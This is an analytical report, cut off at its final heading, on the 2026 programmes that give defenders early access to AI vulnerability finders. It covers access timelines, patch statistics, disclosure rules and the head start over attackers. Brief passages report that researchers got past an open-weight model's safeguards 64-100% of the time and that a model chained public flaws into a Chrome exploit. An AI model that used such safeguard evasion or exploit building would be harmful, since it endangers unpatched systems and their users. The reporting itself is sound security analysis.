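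Early tests suggest that most of the reports are genuine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid. With a sample of 97, the true invalid rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The testers did not check lower-rated findings, and Anthropic warns that reports can exaggerate severity or be wrong about what a project considers safe.

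Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports, including the raw model output, were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He described the AI-written reports of about 18 months earlier as "appalling". A working exploit helped most, because an engineer could use it to confirm the flaw immediately.

If the quality holds up, false reports will be less of a burden than real ones that nobody has time to fix. The 97 findings came from 48 projects, about two per project. At five hours per finding, a project would need around ten hours to check them, which a funded team could manage but a lone volunteer might not. The scans are free, but Anthropic says the service is meant for teams that already keep up with confirmed high and critical reports and have time to investigate more, so overstretched projects are not its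 intended users.

Anthropic's usual policy allows it to publish a confirmed flaw 90 days after notifying the maintainers, which puts pressure on them to produce a patch. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner have no deadline unless Anthropic later confirms them, and projects can pause the reports or leave the service. Maintainers therefore don't have to rush to fix something that may not be real, but a genuine flaw could go unaddressed for months while attackers get models capable of finding it.

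### Patch the Planet: engineers along with the tokens

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a more labour-intensive initiative, announced on 22 June. Security engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find flaws, then check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the problem, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating and write a patch in the form the project prefers. Maintainers decide which changes to accept and how to disclose the flaws. Two other firms, HackerOne and Calif, help sort reports and disclose flaws.

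Projects also get ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and credits for their development work, and some get access to Codex Security. The most valuable benefit is probably the week of an engineer's time, including patches, that Trail of Bits offers selected projects.

In the first week, the firm's engineers worked on 19 projects, including the Python and Go programming languages and cURL, a data transfer tool built into many products. They submitted 64 public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and maintainers had accepted 37 by the time Trail of Bits published its account. Many did not fix security flaws, but instead added tests, automatic checks or features that the maintainers had wanted for a while. The total is therefore a poor measure of flaws removed, but it shows that the projects received useful labour.

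GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing system for a heavily reviewed software library in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. Clear reports can also lead to very quick repairs when maintainers are available. The engineers privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, and its maintainers wrote and accepted all eight fixes within hours.

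The press report on the launch puts the opening effort at 25 engineers, about a fifth of the firm's staff, for five days. With eight-hour days, that is 1,000 hours, or about 53 hours per project. At $80 an hour, the labour would be worth roughly $4,200 per project, though specialists of this kind normally charge much more.

The programme needs so much skilled labour that it can spread only so far. At 19 projects a week, the same team would need about ten years to reach the 10,000 projects that Alpha-Omega hopes to help. OpenAI and Trail of Bits are trying to get more from the engineers' time by leaving tools behind. After the engineer moves on, participating projects can use the credits to run the firm's methods for removing duplicates, sorting reports and drafting patches.

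## Which organisations got access first, and which waited?

Credits and visiting engineers mostly help organisations that already have access, and Anthropic gave access to the best-equipped ones first. It named twelve organisations, including itself, when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Ordinary security teams, small utilities and individual researchers could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until 6 October, 182 days later.

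The table counts days from 7 April and includes OpenAI's main steps over the same period.

| Day | Date (2026) | Developer | Who gained access or could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −61 | 5 February | OpenAI | Individuals who passed an identity check; a few organisations, with more permissive models |
| 0 | 7 April | Anthropic | Twelve named organisations and more than 40 others |
| 7 | 14 April | OpenAI | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber |
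| 56 | 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 125 | 10 August | OpenAI | Approved individuals and organisations, in the Blue and Red tiers |
| 136 | 21 August | Anthropic | Companies on the Enterprise plan, through Claude Security only |
| 149 | 3 September | OpenAI | Utilities, local governments and other defenders with few resources, at subsidised rates |
| 182 | 6 October | Anthropic | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers and individual researchers |
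| 184 | 8 October | Anthropic | Suppliers that protect infrastructure operators, in a dedicated programme |

Some organisations got access on a different date from the one in the table. Many launch partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, and the June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use it.

### From cloud companies to ordinary security teams

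Seven of the partners Anthropic named in April supply the computers, chips, networks and cloud services that other organisations run on: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are security companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank and the Linux Foundation the only non-profit. None of these partners runs a power grid, a water system or a hospital. Anthropic did not publish the names of the other 40 or so.

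By the end of May, some British financial institutions also had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The large expansion came on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries the first group had barely covered. The new members include Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and the South Korean firms Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026).

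Anthropic noted that many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, so a new member from the power or water industry was not necessarily a utility. Hitachi, which supplies energy and railway systems, joined in June and was using Mythos Preview by late July to speed up security checks on infrastructure (Hitachi, 2026). A utility that buys Hitachi's equipment may benefit from that work without using the model.

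Justin Beals, chief executive of the security start-up Strike Graph, objected to the secrecy around the list. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), he warned that organisations cleared to use these models become valuable targets, and called for continuous checks that they meet the security rules. Publishing every name would let outsiders ask how a member protects its access, but it would also give attackers a list of targets.

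In August, Anthropic let any company on its Enterprise plan scan its own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, at ordinary token rates. This was most useful to companies that write a lot of software. The October programme was the first to accept applications for direct use from anyone doing defensive work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that eligible applicants included researchers with a record of finding vulnerabilities.

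OpenAI admitted individuals from the start, and by September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, about ten times as many as Glasswing had members. Help Net Security reported that they included cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law-enforcement agencies. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's covers both of its tiers, and one of them, Blue, still blocks most attack work. The underlying models were fairly close in capability, though. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) cites a UC Berkeley test in which Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known vulnerabilities and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

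### The NSA had it and CISA did not

The unnamed group reportedly included an American intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources on 19 April who said the agency was using Mythos Preview. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was trying to make its contractors stop using the company's products. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, though most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

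Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model. Security teams at banks, power plants and other operators look to CISA, a civilian agency, for threat intelligence and advice on what to fix first. CISA would normally also take a leading role in working out how a model like Mythos could help them, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026).

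Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. The Trump administration had been shrinking CISA for a year, and the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios found no proof that the cuts caused the delay.

These reports rest on anonymous sources. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment on the second, and the NSA did not respond to questions about the first. Reuters asked CISA in June about federal agencies' use of the model, but CPO Magazine reports that the agency's representative never followed up. CISA may have gained access later without announcing it. In the first weeks, however, the staff at CISA, infrastructure operators' usual government adviser, had probably never used Mythos.

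### ENISA waited until September

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not yet have access to Mythos when several outlets reported in June that it and NATO had gained access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had described the agency on 1 June as "set to" receive access, and an ENISA spokesperson told reporters that the conditions were "still being agreed".

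On 10 September, day 156, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA had supposedly joined in the expansion 100 days earlier. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report) and *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) both describe the delay.

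Anthropic and the Commission had spent months negotiating the type and scope of access when an American export restriction interrupted foreign use in June. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that after the American government lifted the restriction on 30 June, Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. According to an unnamed source in the Bloomberg report, the British government's AI Security Institute, an early tester of the original Mythos, did not receive 5.1 either.

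ENISA got OpenAI's models sooner. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency could use GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. OpenAI has also given access to the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

NATO's access is less clear. Techzine still counted it among Glasswing's roughly 200 members in September, but the June lists were wrong about when ENISA would start, so they are weak evidence that NATO was using a Mythos model by then. Its use of OpenAI's models is better documented. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts it at up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for about 700 of the hypothetical scans described earlier.

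European governments complained while they waited for access. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software their banks and governments use. Thirty members of the European Parliament asked in May for ENISA to test such models. Commission officials flew to San Francisco to argue for access, and BNP Paribas, a French bank, began working on a European alternative with the AI developer Mistral.

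European organisations could still install the resulting repairs to shared software, but they could not search their own code. They also had no way to learn about a serious flaw before its patch came out, so they had no time to prepare other protection.

### Why Anthropic started with the largest suppliers

Anthropic chose the June partners based on how much damage one successful attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic reached this estimate. The harm would also depend on which service failed and for how long.

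A small utility could never qualify on that measure. Ten thousand water systems that each serve 10,000 people would have to fail together to affect 100 million. They might if they all used the same faulty controller, but then only the controller's manufacturer could repair it. Before Glasswing existed, the policy researchers had already made this argument for putting suppliers first.

Cleaveland objects that the models will do the most harm to organisations that are already least able to protect themselves or recover. Her examples are food banks, volunteer fire departments, public schools, and rural electricity and water providers. They often have no security specialist, and she thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to keep up with monthly patches.

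One of her own cases supports both sides. In May attackers exploited a flaw in Canvas, a program that schools and universities use to run courses, and disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions. Very few of those institutions could have found the flaw themselves, so giving the supplier early access would have been the best chance of preventing the attack. But after the attack, each institution had to work out what the attackers had taken and how to keep teaching, and a patched version of Canvas would not do that for them.

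On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If the first of these models arrived after six months, on 2 December, the launch partners would have had 239 days to prepare and the June group at most 183. An organisation that applied on the first day of the October programme would have had 57 days, minus the time for approval, even though organisations in this last group usually take the longest to make repairs.

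Anthropic said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about 0.1% of them.

### What can a rural utility do with permission?

A rural utility has been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access since October, but it may have no staff to use the access. In a 2024 survey cited by StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80% of responding local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that supports public bodies, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have one person for all its technology or security work. Daily tasks leave that person little time to set up formal security routines.

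The research StateScoop cites found that 46% of state governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 35% of local governments, and attributed part of the gap to money. When a programme is open to both, states will tend to apply first because they have people to write the application. California and Texas were among the first participants in Anthropic's June programme for state and local governments, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. The programme includes hands-on support and weekly training, which smaller members need more than the credits.

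The best evidence that people matter more than tools comes from outside AI. Cleaveland cites a Cyber Readiness Institute study which found that water utilities working with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security resilience programme as utilities working alone, so at most a third of those working alone finished.

If utilities could choose whether to have a coach, the ones that asked for help may have been more motivated to begin with. Completing the programme also does not guarantee that a utility can withstand an attack, which is harder to measure. Still, the resilience programme required less specialised work than using a frontier model does. A utility that cannot finish a structured course alone is unlikely to work out which of dozens of suspected flaws in its control software are real and persuade a vendor to fix them.

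According to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas*, the FBI announced on 30 July that 27 water providers in at least seven states had reported incidents. Attackers had targeted the devices that control physical equipment and disrupted operations. Investigators have linked the attacks to groups backed by Iran.

### Who is trying to reach small operators, and who pays?

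Since June, AI developers, volunteers and the American government have all started or expanded programmes that give small operators some practical help.

| Programme | Start | Help for small operators | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's state and local government programme | June 2026 | Public models, weekly training, hands-on support | Anthropic |
| DEF CON Franklin's monitoring offer | August 2026 | Monitoring and protection for water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | DEF CON Franklin, which is seeking charitable grants |
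| Project Watershed 250 | August 2026 | Security services for water utilities in Texas | The federal government and participating companies |
| OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC | September 2026 | Daybreak access, guided training, hands-on assistance | OpenAI, as part of its September commitment |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | October 2026 | Repairs and services from existing suppliers | Anthropic provides engineers; it has not said who covers computing costs |
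| University clinics and state volunteer corps | Before 2026 | Advice and emergency help | Mostly universities, states and charities, with volunteers giving their time |

#### Training through MS-ISAC

OpenAI's pilot works through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which CIS runs and whose thousands of members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. Participants use OpenAI's models to find, confirm, prioritise and fix vulnerabilities, with help from trainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* reports that the partners intend to expand the pilot once they have a repeatable method.

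MS-ISAC is a sensible choice for OpenAI's new service because small public bodies already know it and get warnings from it. But it lost federal support for its existing services in 2025, when CISA ended its cooperative agreement with CIS. CIS warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments more exposed to foreign attackers.

OpenAI has not published the number of participants. It has publicised a September meeting for utilities that together provide essential services to more than half the American population. A group serving that many people must include many of the country's largest utilities, so the meeting gives little indication of whether OpenAI is reaching small ones.

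#### Anthropic works through suppliers

The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program gives models, on-site engineers and research on current threats to companies that already protect infrastructure. *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists eleven founding partners. They are the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC; the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks; and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. At least four were already in Glasswing.

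The partners use these resources to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. A utility with no security staff can get a repair or a warning through a product it already owns, without applying for anything. Anthropic had announced a similar plan for hospitals and other operators in August, when it began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools so customers could use it there.

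The suppliers also have knowledge that Anthropic lacks. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, points out that developers have built and tested most flaw-finding AI tools on ordinary office and internet software. Flaws in industrial software carry different risks, and the equipment stays in service much longer. Sabin notes that it is still unclear how the partners will test and deploy fixes without interrupting a utility's operations.

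Reaching operators through suppliers works best for operators that can afford those suppliers. A large electricity company may have contracts with several of the eleven partners, while a rural water system may have none. The water system could still benefit if, say, Rockwell Automation patched a controller it uses, but somebody would have to install the update. If the partners have to pay for the model, they may pass the cost on to customers. In its article on OpenAI's September programme, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), Axios said that many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical equipment.

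#### Volunteers, clinics and paid monitoring

Cleaveland wants more money for people who already help small organisations in person. University clinics send students and staff to advise local bodies. Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio have civilian cyber corps, whose volunteers help during emergencies. Arizona, Texas, Oregon and other states have regional security centres that give public agencies and infrastructure operators free, continuing support. She suggests AI developers give shared centres like these early access to defensive models, so one trained team could use the models for many organisations.

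The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. If 45,000 of these small systems each needed 20 hours of coaching (an invented figure), the total would be 900,000 hours, or a year's work for about 450 people. That is a modest staff for a national programme. But if 3,000 volunteers shared the work, each would have to give 300 hours, and few people with full-time jobs could do that.

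DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has begun to add paid services to its volunteer work. In August, the group and a water industry trade body announced that they would pay security companies to monitor and protect utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

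A utility can benefit from monitoring without operating a frontier model or reading its reports. Monitoring can also catch intruders who get in through a weak password or an exposed control panel, weaknesses that a search for flaws in a supplier's code would miss. Project Watershed 250 offers similar help in Texas, where the White House and the state are running a six-month pilot with companies including Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Dragos. Water utilities, including rural ones, pay nothing, and the results will inform any expansion to other states.

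Utilities need monitoring for as long as they operate, so a single grant will not cover it. At a hypothetical price of $5,000 a year per utility, protecting all 45,000 small systems would cost $225 million a year. DEF CON Franklin is seeking charitable grants to pay for its part, but its founder told Geller that the federal government will eventually have to step in.

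## Did the head start make systems safer?

Defenders with early access found far more flaws than anyone has yet repaired. It is harder to tell how much safer this made people, because the published totals cover flaws found and patches released, but not patches installed.

The totals also combine flaws at different stages of checking. A candidate is a possible flaw that the model has flagged. A verified or confirmed flaw is one that somebody has checked and found to be real. Reporters often use "found" for both, though most candidates have not yet been checked.

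### Results in May

On 22 May, six weeks after Project Glasswing launched, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which handles and protects a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

Mozilla's result is more informative because it measures repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched longer or covered more code the second time, so the increase may not be due entirely to the model.

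In open-source software, Anthropic does the scanning itself and publishes the number of flaws at each stage. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. In April, reviewers of a much smaller sample had given exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time.

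Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by then, and that 75 of them (14%) had patches. It gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

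The same update gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw, which is hard to reconcile with only 14% having been patched. If Anthropic had sent the reports evenly over 60 days and every flaw had the same chance of being patched each day, with an average wait of two weeks, about 77% would have had patches by 22 May. Unannounced patches and a late rush of reports could explain part of the difference. But an average taken only from completed patches leaves out the slow ones, so two weeks is probably too short an estimate for the flaws still unpatched.

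Companies repairing their own code moved faster, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed to these companies being able to change the code themselves, without going through volunteer maintainers. The comparison suggests that control over the code can affect the number of repairs more than access to the strongest model does, but it doesn't show that Opus was better at finding flaws.

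### From candidate to patch

The table compares the open-source figures on the dashboard Anthropic opened in May with those in its November update. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
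| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without outside review, so the stages are not a strict sequence. In November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. Other flaws have passed review but have not yet been reported.

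Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, while the share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. They patched 532 flaws between the two dates, or about 100 a month. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458, which would take nearly four years to clear at that rate. The number that need patches is smaller, because some reports are wrong and others describe flaws that a maintainer would reasonably leave alone.

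The dashboard carries a warning that a released patch may not be widely installed. In May, Anthropic said that patched software was reaching users much more quickly, but two of its three examples concern how many patches companies produce. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its patch count to keep growing. The third example, Oracle, comes closer to showing that systems were protected, because Oracle was fixing flaws faster in its cloud as well as in its products. A cloud provider can patch its own servers without waiting for customers, but a water utility that runs a vendor's software on its own equipment still has to install the patch itself.

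### Why 9,300 patches is not a fix rate

Anthropic published much larger totals on 6 October. According to Help Net Security, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the work led to more than 9,300 patches and that only 33 organisations supplied data.

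The number of patches (9,300) is 7% of the number of flaws (134,500), but this is not the share of flaws that developers fixed. One patch can remove several flaws, and a flaw in a shared component may need a separate patch in each product. A cloud company can repair its own service without releasing a patch. If any of the 33 organisations counted their flaws but not their patches, that would lower the percentage, however many flaws they had repaired. The percentage also doesn't reflect severity. If every patch had removed exactly one serious flaw, developers would have fixed about 28% of the serious flaws and none of the others.

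CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. The 33 respondents are about a sixth of Glasswing's roughly 200 members, so scaling their results up to the full membership would give a similar estimate. That assumes the other members found as many flaws on average, but about 150 members joined on 2 June or later and had less than two months to look before the end of July. The respondents averaged about 3,900 flaws each, but a few very large software companies could account for most of the total.

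Outsiders can't check these figures. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, notes that only the open-source results can be inspected. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public record. This secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming the partners' finds and hides repairs that would count in the programme's favour. In June, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to take its word for the rest.

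### VulnCheck's reviews of the public ledger

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has reviewed the programme's results since April. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from attention to the subject, but it works largely from public records that others can check. Garrity began with CVE records, the entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. In April VulnCheck found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that mentioned Glasswing.

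In May, Anthropic opened a ledger listing each finding it had reported or planned to report. Most entries show little more than a cryptographic hash until the disclosure period ends. In June, Garrity objected to the slow pace in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, and another 168 would do so within a month. At its existing reporting rate, Anthropic would need more than two years to get through its candidates, while other people's tools found the same flaws.

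Garrity also complained early on that the ledger gives severity ratings such as "high" without the underlying measurements, such as whether an attacker needs a password or physical access, so readers can't see why two reviewers disagree. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In the maintainers' view, at least four in ten of Claude's high or critical ratings were too high. Such errors can lead a small team that can fix only a few things before its next outage to spend that time on less serious flaws.

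VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, drew the most attention of the reviews. It counted 217 findings marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists the other entries as 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers with no fix marked, 193 it had not yet reported, 1,654 it had marked as duplicates, and 419 it had withdrawn.

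The dashboard gives 629 patches for the same date, almost three times VulnCheck's figure of 217. KIberblick attributes the difference to definitions. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied, while VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed". The two sources seem to describe the same reports, since the ledger's 217 fixed and 4,866 reported entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. If so, about 412 of the flaws the ledger lists as reported already have a patch.

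The dashboard figures weaken the claim that repairs have stalled. In September Garrity noted that the dashboard listed 421 patches, while the ledger listed 202. By November the dashboard count had risen by 208, so maintainers were still patching roughly 100 flaws a month. The dashboard count is the better estimate of repairs, but critics can fairly fault Anthropic for not keeping its two records consistent.

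VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is even weaker. It took the rise from two duplicates in September to more than 1,600 in November as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic's many repeat reports wasted maintainers' time but do not show that anyone else knew about the flaws. Garrity's September review provides better evidence of outside discovery, since it identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

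VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, or about 17% of the candidates. It also counts a flaw as a true positive if it is real but already known, or if the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact.

The rate can look very different to a maintainer, as it did for the data transfer tool curl. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November and decided on 25 of them. It rejected 19 (76%) as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Experts have examined curl's code unusually closely, so its results may not be typical. But a maintainer who rejects about three reports for every minor flaw confirmed has little reason to open the next one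 quickly.

On 16 November, a week after VulnCheck's review, Anthropic changed its disclosure rules. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) does not mention VulnCheck but addresses one of its main complaints. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, gives the affected software's maintainers 30 more days, and promises to publish the reports from 1 January 2027.

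### A shorter life for secret flaws

The new rules also shorten the normal deadline for later reports. From January, maintainers will have 30 days to deal with a high or critical flaw and 45 days for any other, instead of 90. Anthropic says different models find the same flaws more often as models improve, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. The chosen defenders therefore have less time in which only they know about a flaw.

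Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45. This could hurt operators that patch slowly. If a plant can install updates only during an outage every six months, and patches arrive at random times, it has about a 16% chance of installing a patch before the details are published, down from about 25% under the old rule. For software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, Anthropic promises to agree on a repair schedule with the vendor. The vendor would need to know how long its customers take to install a patch, as well as how long its engineers take to write one.

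### How long did the head start last?

In June, Anthropic forecast that the first widely available model of the Mythos class would arrive in December at the earliest. It arrived in August, when the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports its score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

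*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had been worried about "have now arrived". The researchers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and favours restricting such models. However, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

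Counting from 7 April, the launch partners had a head start of 116 to 146 days, depending on which day in August GLM-5.3 was released. Those that were using Mythos Preview before the announcement had a few weeks more. The June group had 60 to 90 days at most. Ordinary security teams and small utilities had no head start, because they could not apply until at least five weeks after attackers could download GLM-5.3.

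One benchmark can't establish that two models are equally dangerous, and an attacker needs time to put a new model to use. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, which would mean the head start ended in October or early November. It could have ended earlier for some attackers, such as a state with its own unreleased model.

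Competitors' closed models affect the defenders' head start less than their test scores suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored fairly close to Mythos Preview, but it ends the head start only for attackers who can get past its blocks and refusals or steal an approved account.

The head start of four to five months was long enough for a company like Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in its own product, but much too short to clear the queue of flaws reported in open-source software. Under the 90-day rule, a maintainer who received a report on 22 May had until 20 August, when GLM-5.3 was either already out or days from release. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patches. Those were the known open-source repairs from the whole period, and some users would still have had to install them.

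The end of the head start also made unpatched systems easier to attack through already public flaws. In a test that Kumari describes, Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

### Have attackers used the flaws?

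By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. It had evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a website publishing system, that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck concludes that the danger of these discoveries was overstated.

The share is low. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, and at that rate they would have exploited about six of Anthropic's 442. If each flaw independently carried that risk, the chance of two or fewer being exploited would be about 5%. But many of the 442 had been public for only a few months, which gave attackers less time to use them, and defenders don't detect every attack.

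A successful programme would also produce a low rate of exploitation. If defenders find a dangerous flaw first and users install the patch quickly, attackers never get to use the flaw. A low rate could therefore mean either that the flaws were harmless or that the repairs worked. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers could have used, and how many systems were still exposed when attackers could have used them.

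The overall danger may have changed even though the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%. If AI tools double the number of recorded flaws and the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many. At 1.4%, the 93,450 records published by 9 November imply about 1,300 exploited flaws in 2026.

Attacks on infrastructure continued during the head start. The clearest examples are the attacks on 27 American water providers that the FBI disclosed in July, which early access for software companies evidently did not prevent. These attacks don't mean the programme failed, because many attacks of this kind don't depend on flaws in code. The incidents also don't show how many attacks there would have been without the programme.

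Anthropic does describe one case of direct harm avoided. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But the fraud did not depend on a software flaw, and a bank's ordinary fraud checks might have caught it too.

### What would a sound comparison need?

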